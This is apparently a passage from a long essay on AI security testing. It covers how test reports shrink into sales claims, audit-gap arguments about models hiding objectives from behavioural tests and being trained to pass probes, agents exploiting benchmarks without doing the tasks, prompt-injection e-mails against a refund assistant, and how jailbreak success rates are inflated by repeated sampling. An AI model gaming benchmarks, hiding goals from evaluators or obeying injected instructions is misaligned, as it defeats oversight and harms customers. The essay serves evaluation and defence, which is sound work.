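The number of runs can help the support assistant's buyers only if they know it, and they probably won't. They will see something its maker took from the tester's report, such as a one-page summary, an answer on a form or a phrase on a website. Each of these can be accurate and still leave out a fact the tester had good reason to include.

### From 80 checks to two words

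The wording in this table is hypothetical, but companies routinely use documents like these to sell software.

| Document | Who writes it | Statement | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | The tester | "In March, version 2.3 passed 80 listed checks, each run once. The payment service was out of scope." | |
| Summary for managers | The tester or the maker | "In March, version 2.3 passed all 80 security checks." | The single runs and the untested payment service |
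| Attestation letter | The tester | "We assessed the assistant in March and found no open high-risk issues." | The version, and the number and content of the checks |
| Sales questionnaire | The buyer asks, the maker answers | "Has a third party tested the AI's security?" "Yes." | The date and the result |
| Website | The maker | "Independently tested" | That the test concerned the AI's security |

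Readers who don't know that each test was run only once can't see the statistical limits on what a pass can prove. Unless told what the tests covered, a shop owner could also reasonably assume that "all 80 security checks" covered the whole refund process, from the e-mail to the payment.

Once the letter no longer names the version tested, a result from March can seem to describe the current product. The maker may switch to a new model in May and keep sending out the same letter. In TechRadar's *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who’s attesting the agent?*, a director at Vanta describes vendor questionnaires that companies complete once and file away while the risk changes. Vanta sells software that keeps such evidence up to date, so it benefits from this worry, but the complaint applies to any test of a product that changes often.

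The questionnaire leaves out the test result, so the maker could truthfully answer "yes" even if the assistant had failed 30 of the 80 checks and nobody had fixed anything. The answer does show that the maker was willing to pay for a test, though that isn't always a good sign.

The word "independently" also suggests more independence than the tester has. The tester works for a different company, but the maker chose that company, paid it and agreed the scope of the test.

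Failures can disappear even earlier if the assistant passes a retest. Suppose it failed 11 of the 80 checks in the first round and passed them on the retest. "Passed all 80" in the summary is accurate for the final result, but it leaves out the 11 failures. A buyer who knew about them could ask whether the maker had fixed the weaknesses or only blocked the inputs used in the first round.

### McGraw's badness-ometer

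Gary McGraw, who has written several books on software security, objected to this use of test results twenty years ago. In the book excerpt published as Princeton CITP's *Software Security*, he calls automated security tests "badness-ometers" and pictures a dial that runs from "deep trouble" to "who knows", with no reading for "secure". A program that fails a simple prepared test needs serious work, but if it passes them all, its owner still doesn't know whether it is secure.

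McGraw argued that the tests send prepared inputs to a program from outside, while real attackers take software apart, learn how it works and make it do things its designers never intended. Prepared inputs won't reach the many flaws that lie in a program's design. The tools of the time also tested only input that arrived as web traffic, although programs take input by many other routes. Testing of the support assistant has the same gap if all 80 checks arrive as e-mails and none goes through the notes it keeps on customers. In Dr. Dobb's, McGraw added that penetration testing becomes less effective as applications become less standard. LLM applications vary a lot, since each has its own instructions, data and tools.

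He still supported testing. In an interview for ADTmag's *Security beyond the Badness-ometers* (2006), he said poking the code with a stick was better than doing nothing, as long as nobody celebrated a reading of zero. In a 2011 post to the Secure Coding mailing list, he suggested that everyone buy one of these tools and use it. He thought they were best suited to buyers, who could reject a product that failed simple checks.

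On McGraw's account, then, a buyer should take failures seriously and give passes little weight. Sales documents make this difficult because they tend to report only the passes.

Taken literally, though, "who knows" is too pessimistic. Eighty clean results are good evidence that attacks of the same kind don't routinely succeed, which counts modestly in the system's favor. But the results cover only the attack routes and version the tester tried, and a buyer can't tell from the phrase "independently tested" which those were.

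*No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), extends the argument to AI. McGraw, who co-founded BIML, wrote the paper with Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett. They compare AI security today with software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on penetration testing and one kind of memory error, the buffer overflow. They think the field now concentrates on prompt injection and red teaming in much the same way.

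They are harsher about benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and call today's security benchmarks "Halloween costumes in a security theater". One complaint is that publishing a benchmark contaminates it, because models can learn the answers. They also cite UC Berkeley research showing that an agent could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks by exploiting them, without completing a single task. That finding is about automatic scoring, and a person who reads the support assistant's replies and checks whether a refund went out would be harder to fool.

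They also point out that a model can be good at security work, such as finding bugs in code, and still be easy to attack. If the support assistant's maker advertises that the underlying model scored well on a cybersecurity benchmark, the buyer learns very little about whether an e-mail can trick the assistant into paying.

In announcing the paper, BIML (2026) advised companies to use benchmarks only to compare models on specific tasks, to invest in security processes, and to support research on what happens inside models. The emphasis on process comes from software, where security specialists moved over 30 years from outside tests to reviews of code and design, and then to standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model, which covers the security activities a company carries out. Schneier (2026) recommended the paper in the blog post *On AI Security*. Fortune (2026) reports that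 many people at a meeting on AI security, including McGraw, pointed to such earlier transitions or expected the industry to catch up.

But Power's complaint that auditors check records more than work applies here too. A company could complete a list of security activities for show as easily as a list of attacks. BIML's advice partly allows for this, since it says the first job is to identify which activities reliably reduce risk. Until somebody does that for AI, a process score may be no better a promise of security than "80 of 80".

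### The audit gap

Governments may be making the same mistake with much larger claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and official guidelines increasingly expect evidence of properties that behavioral tests can't establish. Their main example is the absence of hidden objectives, or goals a model pursues without its developer's knowledge.

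They call it an audit gap when the evidence accepted under a law or guideline assumes more access to an AI system than independent evaluators can normally get. They compare the two levels of access for each law or guideline, on a scale that ranges from sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, through documents, partial access to the model's internals and full access, to inspection by the state.

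They also define fragile assurance. A safety claim, even a true one, is fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the claim.

The definition fits the support assistant well, although Seth and Sankarapu had larger risks in mind. Another tester who receives the 80 inputs and version 2.3 can check the original finding, but not the claim "independently tested", because it doesn't specify the inputs or the version. If the buyer takes that phrase to mean "secure", the claim also goes far beyond the evidence.

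Their strongest argument, however, doesn't apply to an assistant that is merely easy to trick. A model that hides a bad property during tests leaves the same record as a model without that property, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is exactly 1, and even a million clean runs wouldn't change the odds that the model has the property. An easily tricked assistant isn't hiding anything. Attacks on it will succeed in some proportion of runs, and enough tests with the right attacks will reveal that.

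Seth and Sankarapu accept this distinction. They say behavioral tests are often adequate for narrow properties, such as robustness against specified inputs. On that view, the tester's original sentence is sound, and the problem arises when someone summarizes it.

The inventory has 21 rows. Seventeen are laws, guidelines and other instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four are comparisons, including a vetoed California bill, SB-1047. In the full table, 16 rows are amber, meaning evaluators could partly check the claims with special access. Three are red, meaning the necessary access isn't available at scale, and a United Nations resolution has no rating. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a governance questionnaire, has the best rating, a mix of green and amber, because behavioral tests can support most of its claims.

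The counts need some caution. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They acknowledge that the ratings involve judgment about what evaluators should be able to obtain. Their table gives California's SB-53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act the same access level but rates SB-53 red and Article 55 amber, so access alone doesn't determine the color. The paper also refers to four red rows, but the table has three.

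The paper's entry for SB-53, one of the four rows checked, has a more serious problem. The paper says that SB-53 dropped SB-1047's civil penalties, but SB-53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The paper is right that SB-53 doesn't require an independent audit before launch. This is a position paper, and its inventory is more useful for showing where claims don't match the evidence than for measuring how often that happens.

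Seth and Sankarapu blame what they call an incentive gradient. Companies want to launch quickly, governments want their industries to compete, and behavioral tests are easier than studying a model's internals. All three favor relying on behavioral tests. Once one law accepts them as evidence, lawmakers are likely to copy the standard in the next. Seth and Sankarapu present these incentives as a reason to expect the gap to persist, but don't claim to have proved the cause.

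Seth and Sankarapu propose legal wording that separates narrow, testable claims from claims that a hidden property is absent. They also want a voluntary pilot in which evaluators examine models' internals, for example with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals. They cite an experiment in which these probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The support assistant's maker probably couldn't use this method, because companies that rent a model from a developer rarely get access to its internals. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that developers could train a model to pass the probe, much as a vendor can train a product to pass 80 known checks.

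### Who chooses and pays the tester

Few researchers have measured how the market for AI security tests affects the honesty of the testing. Older kinds of certification provide better evidence, and the first question is whether companies that seek certification are safer than those that don't.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared lists of certified websites with outside data on safety problems such as spam and unwanted software. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of website seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

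Adverse selection occurs when those with the most to hide are the keenest to take part. Suppose that 100 vendors sell support assistants and half have serious weaknesses. An easy certificate is worth most to vendors who can't earn trust in other ways, so 30 of the 50 weak vendors buy one, but only 15 of the 50 sound ones do. Two-thirds of certified vendors are then weak, compared with half of all vendors, so the certificate is a bad sign. If 80% of the weak applicants failed the test and all the sound ones passed, six weak vendors and 15 sound ones would be certified, and the weak share would fall to 29%.

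Those numbers are assumptions, and the effect may be smaller for AI tests. A website could get a seal cheaply, while five days of a tester's time costs much more. Large buyers may also require a test from every vendor, so sound vendors would have to buy one too. Still, Edelman's results are a good reason not to treat buying a test as evidence of security.

Online shops that take card payments must meet the payment card industry's security standard, and approved companies scan their websites for violations. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested six of the industry's scanners on BuggyCart, a fake shop they built with 35 vulnerabilities they could switch on and off. None of the scanners fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and scanners issued certificates even though major vulnerabilities remained.

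The researchers also wrote their own lightweight scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. An attacker might not be able to exploit some of these violations, and the figure doesn't measure how many sites were broken into.

BuggyCart was a positive control, as a copy of the support assistant with a known weakness would be. The comparison with AI may even make AI tests look better than they are, because a scanner looks for flaws with fairly stable signatures, while a prompt injection can have almost any wording. But a human tester who spends five days on a product may notice things an automated scan would miss.

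Neither study isolates the effect of who pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did so more directly with a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to submit environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The sample had 473 plants, and the researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules. Under those rules:

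- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

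This experiment is the best evidence here that the way auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt an audit, and that different rules can correct much of the problem. But it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeated measurements. It also relied on a physical quantity that a second engineer could measure. In AI security testing, a client could have another tester repeat the 80 checks, but repeating an open-ended attack would be harder.

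A vendor who wants a good report has easier options than getting a tester to invent results. It can leave the payment service out of scope, allow five days instead of ten, or choose a tester known for short reports. The vendor's website can then mislead people even if the tester is completely honest. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from Gujarat that AI security testers invent results. Repeated measurements like those used in Gujarat would catch false entries but wouldn't reveal that the scope was too small.

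### What certificates and laws add

Some certification schemes now cover AI agents specifically. One, AIUC-1, combines an audit of a company's controls with technical tests of the agent. This has an advantage over a one-off letter because the scheme can require companies to repeat the tests to keep the certificate. But like the attestation letter, a certificate is a short statement based on a longer report, and it may leave out which agent, version and tools the tests covered. A buyer may also find a logo more persuasive than a letter.

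Legal duties to test mostly fall on the developers of large AI models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to run and document adversarial tests. SB-53 requires large developers to publish reports on how they assess catastrophic risks, and Seth and Sankarapu note that these reports are the developers' own statements. A small company that builds a support assistant on one of these models would normally have neither duty.

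Buyers can also miss a qualification when the maker truthfully tells them that its assistant runs on a model that its developer tests as EU law requires. The developer tested the model without this assistant's instructions, customer notes or power to issue refunds, so buyers shouldn't count that test as a test of the assistant.

Laws can also lead companies to spend more time on paperwork. In the TechRadar article, Vanta's director reports that more than half of UK security leaders say they spend more time proving security than improving it. UK organizations reported spending about 12 weeks a year on compliance tasks and another nine on reviewing vendors. These figures come from a company that sells a remedy for this problem, and they don't show that the proof was useless, but they suggest why a busy reviewer might accept a "yes" on a form.

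### Weaknesses that testers find and nobody fixes

A test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* describes a 2026 report by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Cobalt used five years of its own test data and a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners. About one in three findings from tests of AI and LLM systems was high-risk, compared with about one in eight for other systems.

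Clients had resolved 38.4% of serious AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of system that Cobalt tracks. The rate had nearly doubled in a year but remained far below the rates for ordinary web applications.

Cobalt gives three reasons: few people understand both security and AI, many projects are new, and the fix sometimes has to come from the company that supplies the model. The support assistant's maker could face the third problem. If the model itself follows instructions hidden in e-mails, the maker can't retrain it and has to either limit what the assistant can do or wait for the supplier to fix it.

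Cobalt has an interest in these numbers because it recommends human-led testing for every AI application. Its clients aren't a random sample of companies, its testers may rate unfamiliar AI problems more severely, and some of the open findings may be recent. Even so, a repair rate this low makes the phrase "no open high-risk issues" one of the most useful parts of the attestation letter. It gives the buyer some information about repairs, which is lost when the questionnaire reduces the phrase to "yes".

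### Whether buyers are to blame

Defenders of testing guides can reply that none of these sales claims come from the guides. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers of AI agents to report what they didn't cover, and a tester who follows it will produce a properly qualified report. If a buyer then reads "tested" as "secure", no list of checks could have prevented that mistake.

Much of this is right. In the hypothetical sale, the buyer also wrote the questionnaire and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers, so the maker couldn't have mentioned the payment service there. Accounting scholars have long described a similar expectation gap, in which users of financial statements expect auditors to verify more than they can. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish it from their own audit gap, but the older idea fits the support assistant's buyers better.

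The reply is less convincing if it treats the buyer as the only person who misreads test reports. Cobalt's survey found that more than half of security leaders said their companies consistently met deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities, while only about one in seven practitioners agreed. Joe Brinkley, who heads offensive security research at Cobalt, told Help Net Security that a dashboard can show leaders an on-track compliance score while engineers face a large backlog. The survey may have reached leaders and practitioners from different companies, so the 42-point gap doesn't prove that leaders misread their own reports. But if people inside a company can form such different impressions of its security, an outside buyer with less information probably won't understand it any better.

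A guide written as a fixed list produces a count, and "80 of 80" looks like a perfect mark, even though nobody knows how many checks a thorough test would need. An open-ended test might produce a few pages about what the tester tried and where time ran out, which are much harder to turn into a score. A vendor could still reduce those pages to "independently tested", so dropping the list wouldn't solve the problem.

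Responsibility also depends on who has the information. The tester knows the test's limits, and the maker can read them in the report. A large bank can refuse to buy until it sees the full report, but a small online shop has little power to insist, may have nobody who can judge 80 test cases, and will probably have to rely on the sentence it was given.

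## Whether shared methods help inexperienced testers

A small business that reads "independently tested" can't tell whether the tester was an expert or had never attacked an LLM application. Few people know both security and AI, so many companies will end up with a beginner. Defenders of shared guides argue that a good checklist improves a beginner's work.

### The case for a minimum

Testers can use a list to recall attacks they might forget and to learn about attacks they have never heard of. People who have spent years on prompt injection can therefore pass on some of what they know to testers they have never met. A list also gives the client a requirement it can enforce. The support assistant's maker can hold testers to a contract for 80 checks, but not to one that only requires ingenuity.

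Suppose a checklist contains 80 attacks, and without it an experienced tester would think of 68 and a beginner would think of 30. The list then adds 12 attacks to the expert's test and 50 to the beginner's. If exactly one of the 80 attacks works, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the list raises the expert's chance of trying it from 85% to 100% and the beginner's from 38% to 100%. These numbers are invented, but the list adds more to the beginner's test whenever the beginner would miss more of its attacks than the expert would. Even an incomplete or year-old list can help a tester who doesn't know everything on it.

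People who work on AI testing have asked for more common ground. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, held a workshop in December 2024 for people from universities, government and companies. Participants acknowledged that AI red teaming had no best practices. CSET suggests that a standards body such as NIST collect and publish best practices, though it doesn't expect this to turn test results into guarantees.

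A checklist could help testers skip fewer attacks, help them find more flaws, or reduce the number of real breaches. Evidence for one of these benefits isn't necessarily evidence for the others, because a tester can run every check and find nothing, and a company can learn about a flaw and never fix it.

### An experiment with AI attackers

The most direct trial would have two groups attack the same LLM application, one with a guide and one without. No such trial seems to have been published.

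The closest experiment uses a language model as the tester. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took the instructions given to human testers in five real exercises. They had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. The model then wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them against five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

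Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm, 15.1% of the time compared with 18.7%. Naming a narrower target didn't reliably help. Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but 5.3% when they emphasized directions for making a particular poison.

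This suggests that a guide should include sample attacks as well as definitions of risks, but the evidence is weak. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so the researchers couldn't separate their effects from those of everything else in the texts. Every attack also followed some instructions, so the experiment didn't simulate a tester without a guide. And the attacking model had probably learned many attack methods in training, so its results can't show whether a guide teaches a human beginner anything new. Feffer and colleagues say simulations can't replace research with people, and hope theirs will encourage such research.

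They also point out that instructions limit which harms a test can reveal. If a tester finds few problems, the reason may be the instructions rather than the system.

### What beginners leave out

The closest comparison with human testers comes from ordinary software. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of finding flaws in OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. Much of the work came from 63 students on a graduate security course, most of whom started the course with little security experience.

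For systematic testing, students and researchers wrote a final set of 131 test cases based on an OWASP standard for web applications. Each had exact steps and an expected result. In one, the tester tries to create an account with a very common password, which the system should reject. For exploratory testing, which is much the same as open-ended testing, 62 students each spent three hours attacking the system in their own way.

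The list gave slightly broader coverage. Systematic testing found flaws in nine of OWASP's ten categories of the main web risks, compared with seven for exploratory testing, but a single flaw that belonged to two categories accounted for the difference.

Beginners using the standard also left things out. Student teams wrote more than 390 test cases, but they generally chose the easier security concepts, and many of their cases were duplicates. The researchers kept 86 and wrote another 45 to improve coverage, but the resulting set still covered only 63 of the 87 applicable requirements. Each team was asked for just 30 cases, so none was trying to cover everything. Still, when a standard lists only requirements, beginners have to work out for themselves how to test them.

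A list with ready-made test cases would probably reduce beginners' omissions more, if the client checks that they complete it. This benefit should carry over to LLM applications and may be larger there, because a new tester has probably heard of weak passwords but may not know that a tool's description can contain hidden instructions. But a beginner can also complete a check badly, for example by sending one clumsy e-mail and recording a pass.

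### Whether testers find more flaws

Elder and colleagues' results are much less favorable to lists when it comes to the number of flaws:

| Method | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Found by no other method | Average finds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic testing from the OWASP standard | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Tools that attack the running system | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
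| Tools that scan the source code | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Exploratory testing found five times as many flaws as systematic testing, and about three times as many per hour. One hundred of the severe flaws it found were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run malicious code in a web page. Without those, it still found 65 severe flaws, about twice as many as systematic testing.

But the comparison wasn't equal. The exploratory sessions came at the end of the course, after the students had written systematic tests for the same system, so the OWASP standard may have already taught them what to look for. The students also had to write their own systematic tests, while a tester with a ready-made guide could start running tests immediately. The 62 students found 185 distinct flaws in 186 hours of exploring, or about one per hour, so a client who hires one such student for three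 hours should expect about three. The rate in the table is higher because it comes from the teams' own reports, and two teams could report the same flaw.

An earlier study found the opposite. Austin and colleagues had used the same methods on three smaller medical systems, and Elder and colleagues compare the results:

| System | Flaws from systematic testing | Excluding logging flaws | Flaws from exploratory testing | Hours of exploratory testing |
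|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR | 63 | 26 | 12 | 30 |
| Tolven | 36 | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| PatientOS | 37 | 4 | 1 | 14 |

One person spent 15 hours on exploratory testing of Tolven and found no flaws. Systematic testing found 36 flaws in the same system, although 29 of them concerned logging, the recording of what users do. Logging flaws were so common in the results because 58 of the 137 test cases dealt with logging. Even without these flaws, systematic testing found 37 flaws across the three systems, while exploratory testing found 13.

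One possible explanation is that testers find little on their own at first, but do better without a list once they have worked through one. If so, beginners should complete the list before exploring. But this is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in their systems, number of testers and possibly rules for counting flaws.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of a checklist from the effect of reminding people about security in *Less is More*. They asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It could write a user's password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break.

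| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| An instruction to look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The instruction and a seven-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Across both flaws, the share found rose from 12% without the instruction to 54% in the three groups that received it, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds rather than probabilities. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when every item was relevant to the code.

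A security tester already knows to look for flaws, so only the last three rows matter for testing guides. They give little support to the idea that a checklist helps competent people find more flaws. But the groups were small, so the tailored checklist's seven-point advantage on MD5 is consistent with anything from a 13-point disadvantage to a 28-point advantage. The reviewers also read only a short piece of code, and a checklist should help more with longer code because there is more to forget.

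Some reviewers said a checklist item had made them go back and notice the logged password. Others missed MD5 because they didn't know it was unsafe, and one had judged it a good choice. This suggests that a reminder to check the method doesn't help someone who thinks the method is fine. Similarly, "check for indirect prompt injection" might not help a beginner test the support assistant, while an example of a malicious e-mail would at least give them something to send.

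Earlier studies of checklists for reviewing software had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, but three others found no significant difference. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* reports that teams became more effective with another kind of shared method, a breadth-first process in which they surveyed widely before examining anything in depth. Unlike a checklist, this process organizes the search for flaws without listing which flaws to look for.

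None of these studies measured whether a list makes testers stop too early. In Elder and colleagues' study, exploratory testing found 157 flaws that no other method did, so testers who stop early could miss flaws like these. They could miss more in an LLM application, where testers can learn from each reply and attacks may need several attempts. But beginners can attack a chatbot in plain English, so they may manage better without a list than the person who spent 15 hours on Tolven.

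### Whether a list reduces harm

Medicine has studied whether a checklist reduces harm. In the first large trial, *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality (2009)*, Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania, to improve teamwork and make care more consistent. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Psych Safety's *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* gives the sample as 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after.

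The trial studied experienced surgical teams, so it suggests that experts can benefit from a list too. But it compared patients before and after the hospitals took part in a program to introduce the checklist. Patient Safety Solutions notes that outcomes improved even though staff didn't complete every item, and that people disagreed over whether the list itself or a change in hospital culture caused the improvement.

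When hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists under a provincial policy, the improvement didn't appear. In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada (2014)*, Urbach and colleagues compared results at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all* reports that the study covered 109,341 operations in the three months before and 106,370 in the three months after. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%, and deaths didn't fall significantly.

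If complications had fallen by the same proportion as in the first trial, Ontario's rate would have dropped to about 2.5%. With so many operations, a fall of more than about 0.2 percentage points would probably have been detected. Ontario also started with a much lower recorded rate, which may mean that its hospitals had less to gain or that its records missed some complications.

Another possible reason is that staff completed the form without doing the checks it listed. Hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted those reports in an editorial described in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014). The health-care publisher Longwoods carried a reply from people who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada. They objected to the study's methods and worried that its conclusions could harm patients.

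A contract that requires a testing guide is more like Ontario's policy than the first trial, since some testers will use the guide only because they have to. AI guides also tend to be much longer than 19 items. After the first trial, Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* said that checklists had to be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in the real world. Surgical teams also don't face an opponent who reads their checklist and looks for what it leaves out.

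Cyber Essentials, a UK government certification scheme, is closer to AI security. It asks organizations to adopt five basic protections against common attacks, such as keeping software up to date and controlling who can use accounts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says certified organizations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, a figure that comes from the company providing the free insurance included with certification. A minister said in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

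The figure doesn't prove that, because careful organizations may be more likely to seek certification. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible organizations held a certificate when the minister spoke, so those that did were unusual.

Suppose that 0.5% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that certification changes nothing. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, the claim rates are about 0.7% and 4.1%. Certified firms then make 82% fewer claims because more of them are careful. With these rates for careful and careless firms, selection alone could produce a difference of at most 90%, so a scheme with no effect would need a larger gap between the two rates to reach 92%. The protections are sensible, and the scheme may well prevent some breaches, but the insurance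 figure doesn't show how many.

The minister also said that organizations that require their suppliers to have the certificate see fewer incidents involving those suppliers. This is somewhat better evidence, because the suppliers have less choice about joining. But an organization that requires the certificate is probably careful about its suppliers in other ways too.

If Cyber Essentials works, small firms without security staff probably have the most to gain, although the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* says Cyber Essentials also protects larger organizations that use other standards. A firm that adopts only the five protections may need to do more, but it is still better protected than it was without them.

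The same isn't necessarily true of a company that pays for 80 attacks on its product. Cyber Essentials lists protections to put in place, while a list of attacks only shows what needs fixing. For the support assistant, the closest equivalent to those protections is the refund limit in the payment service, which the assistant's maker could set up without anyone who knows how to write a malicious e-mail.

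## Whether shared methods make assessments comparable

Defenders also argue that shared guides let buyers compare test results. Suppose a shop owner is choosing between two support assistants. One testing firm reports that 2 of 80 attacks worked on the first assistant. Another firm, using the same guide, reports that 15 of 80 worked on the second. The first assistant looks much safer.

But the owner has one report from each firm, each about a different assistant, and can't tell whether the gap comes from the assistants or the firms. Someone would have to test both assistants in the same way to compare them, and a client would have to give both firms the same assistant to compare the firms.

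### What the two firms would have to match

The two firms could both say they followed the guide and still differ on every row of this hypothetical table.

| What has to match | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who attacks, and what they want) | A customer who wants an undeserved refund | An outsider who wants refunds or other customers' data |
| Access | E-mail only | E-mail and a copy of the system prompt |
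| Attempts per attack | One | Ten |
| Counting rule | The attack succeeds if the one attempt works | The attack succeeds if any attempt works |
| Judge | A person who checks whether money went out | A model that reads the reply |
| System version | March | May, after a change of model |
| Tester's effort | Five days by a beginner | Ten days by a specialist |

Two firms can follow all of the OWASP AI Exchange's advice and still test differently. The advice calls for "several" runs, which could mean three or thirty. One firm may use a human judge and the other a model, and two good testers who tailor their attacks will send different e-mails.

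Differences in the number of attempts and the counting rule could alone explain the owner's two results. Suppose each of the 80 attacks works on 2% of tries against either assistant. A firm that tries each attack once will record about 2 successes on average. A firm that tries each attack ten times and counts any success will record about 15. A third firm that also tries each attack ten times, but counts it only if most tries work, will almost certainly record none.

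### One response against 392

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that published comparisons of attack success rates often have this problem. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which goals attackers have, and what resources and information attackers can use.

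They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires that each test accurately measure the probability it is supposed to measure.

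Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways of jailbreaking a version of Llama 2. One method, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The researchers ran the search for 500 steps, then generated one response to each request. The other method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses words. The researchers generated eight responses with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it succeeded.

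The study reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But an attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. If every request were equally difficult, a success rate of about 0.6% per response would produce the 89%. This doesn't prove that GCG is the better method, since real requests vary in difficulty. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also counting GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

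The researchers then reran part of the study with 100 harmful requests. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, left the success rate for single responses at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But it increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries, because more requests had a small chance of working.

If 20 of 100 attacks always work and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% whether each attack is tried once or 49 times. If each of the 100 attacks instead works on 20% of tries, the rate is 20% after one try and almost 100% after 49. Two support assistants can therefore have the same score on single attempts but differ greatly in how well they resist a thief who keeps trying.

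Extra tries can also make a clever attack look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of sending each request once, unchanged. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time, the best method 88%, and many of the others less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model unchanged, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but a good part of the methods' apparent advantage may have come from having more tries.

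Many of the requests weren't harmful, so the 83% isn't the share for which the model did something harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something. A check on the support assistant would have the same fault if the tester asked, "Can you refund an order without a receipt?" and counted "yes" as a successful attack even though no money had moved.

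Scores for different categories of risk are also hard to compare. If the assistant blocks 95% of prompt injections and 80% of attempts to extract data, the extraction tests may have been harder.

The paper's experiments use jailbreaks on old models, and it doesn't estimate how many commercial test reports contain these errors. But its arithmetic applies to any of those reports. The paper also exempts testing that only looks for examples of bad behavior.

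### A judge that is right 80% of the time

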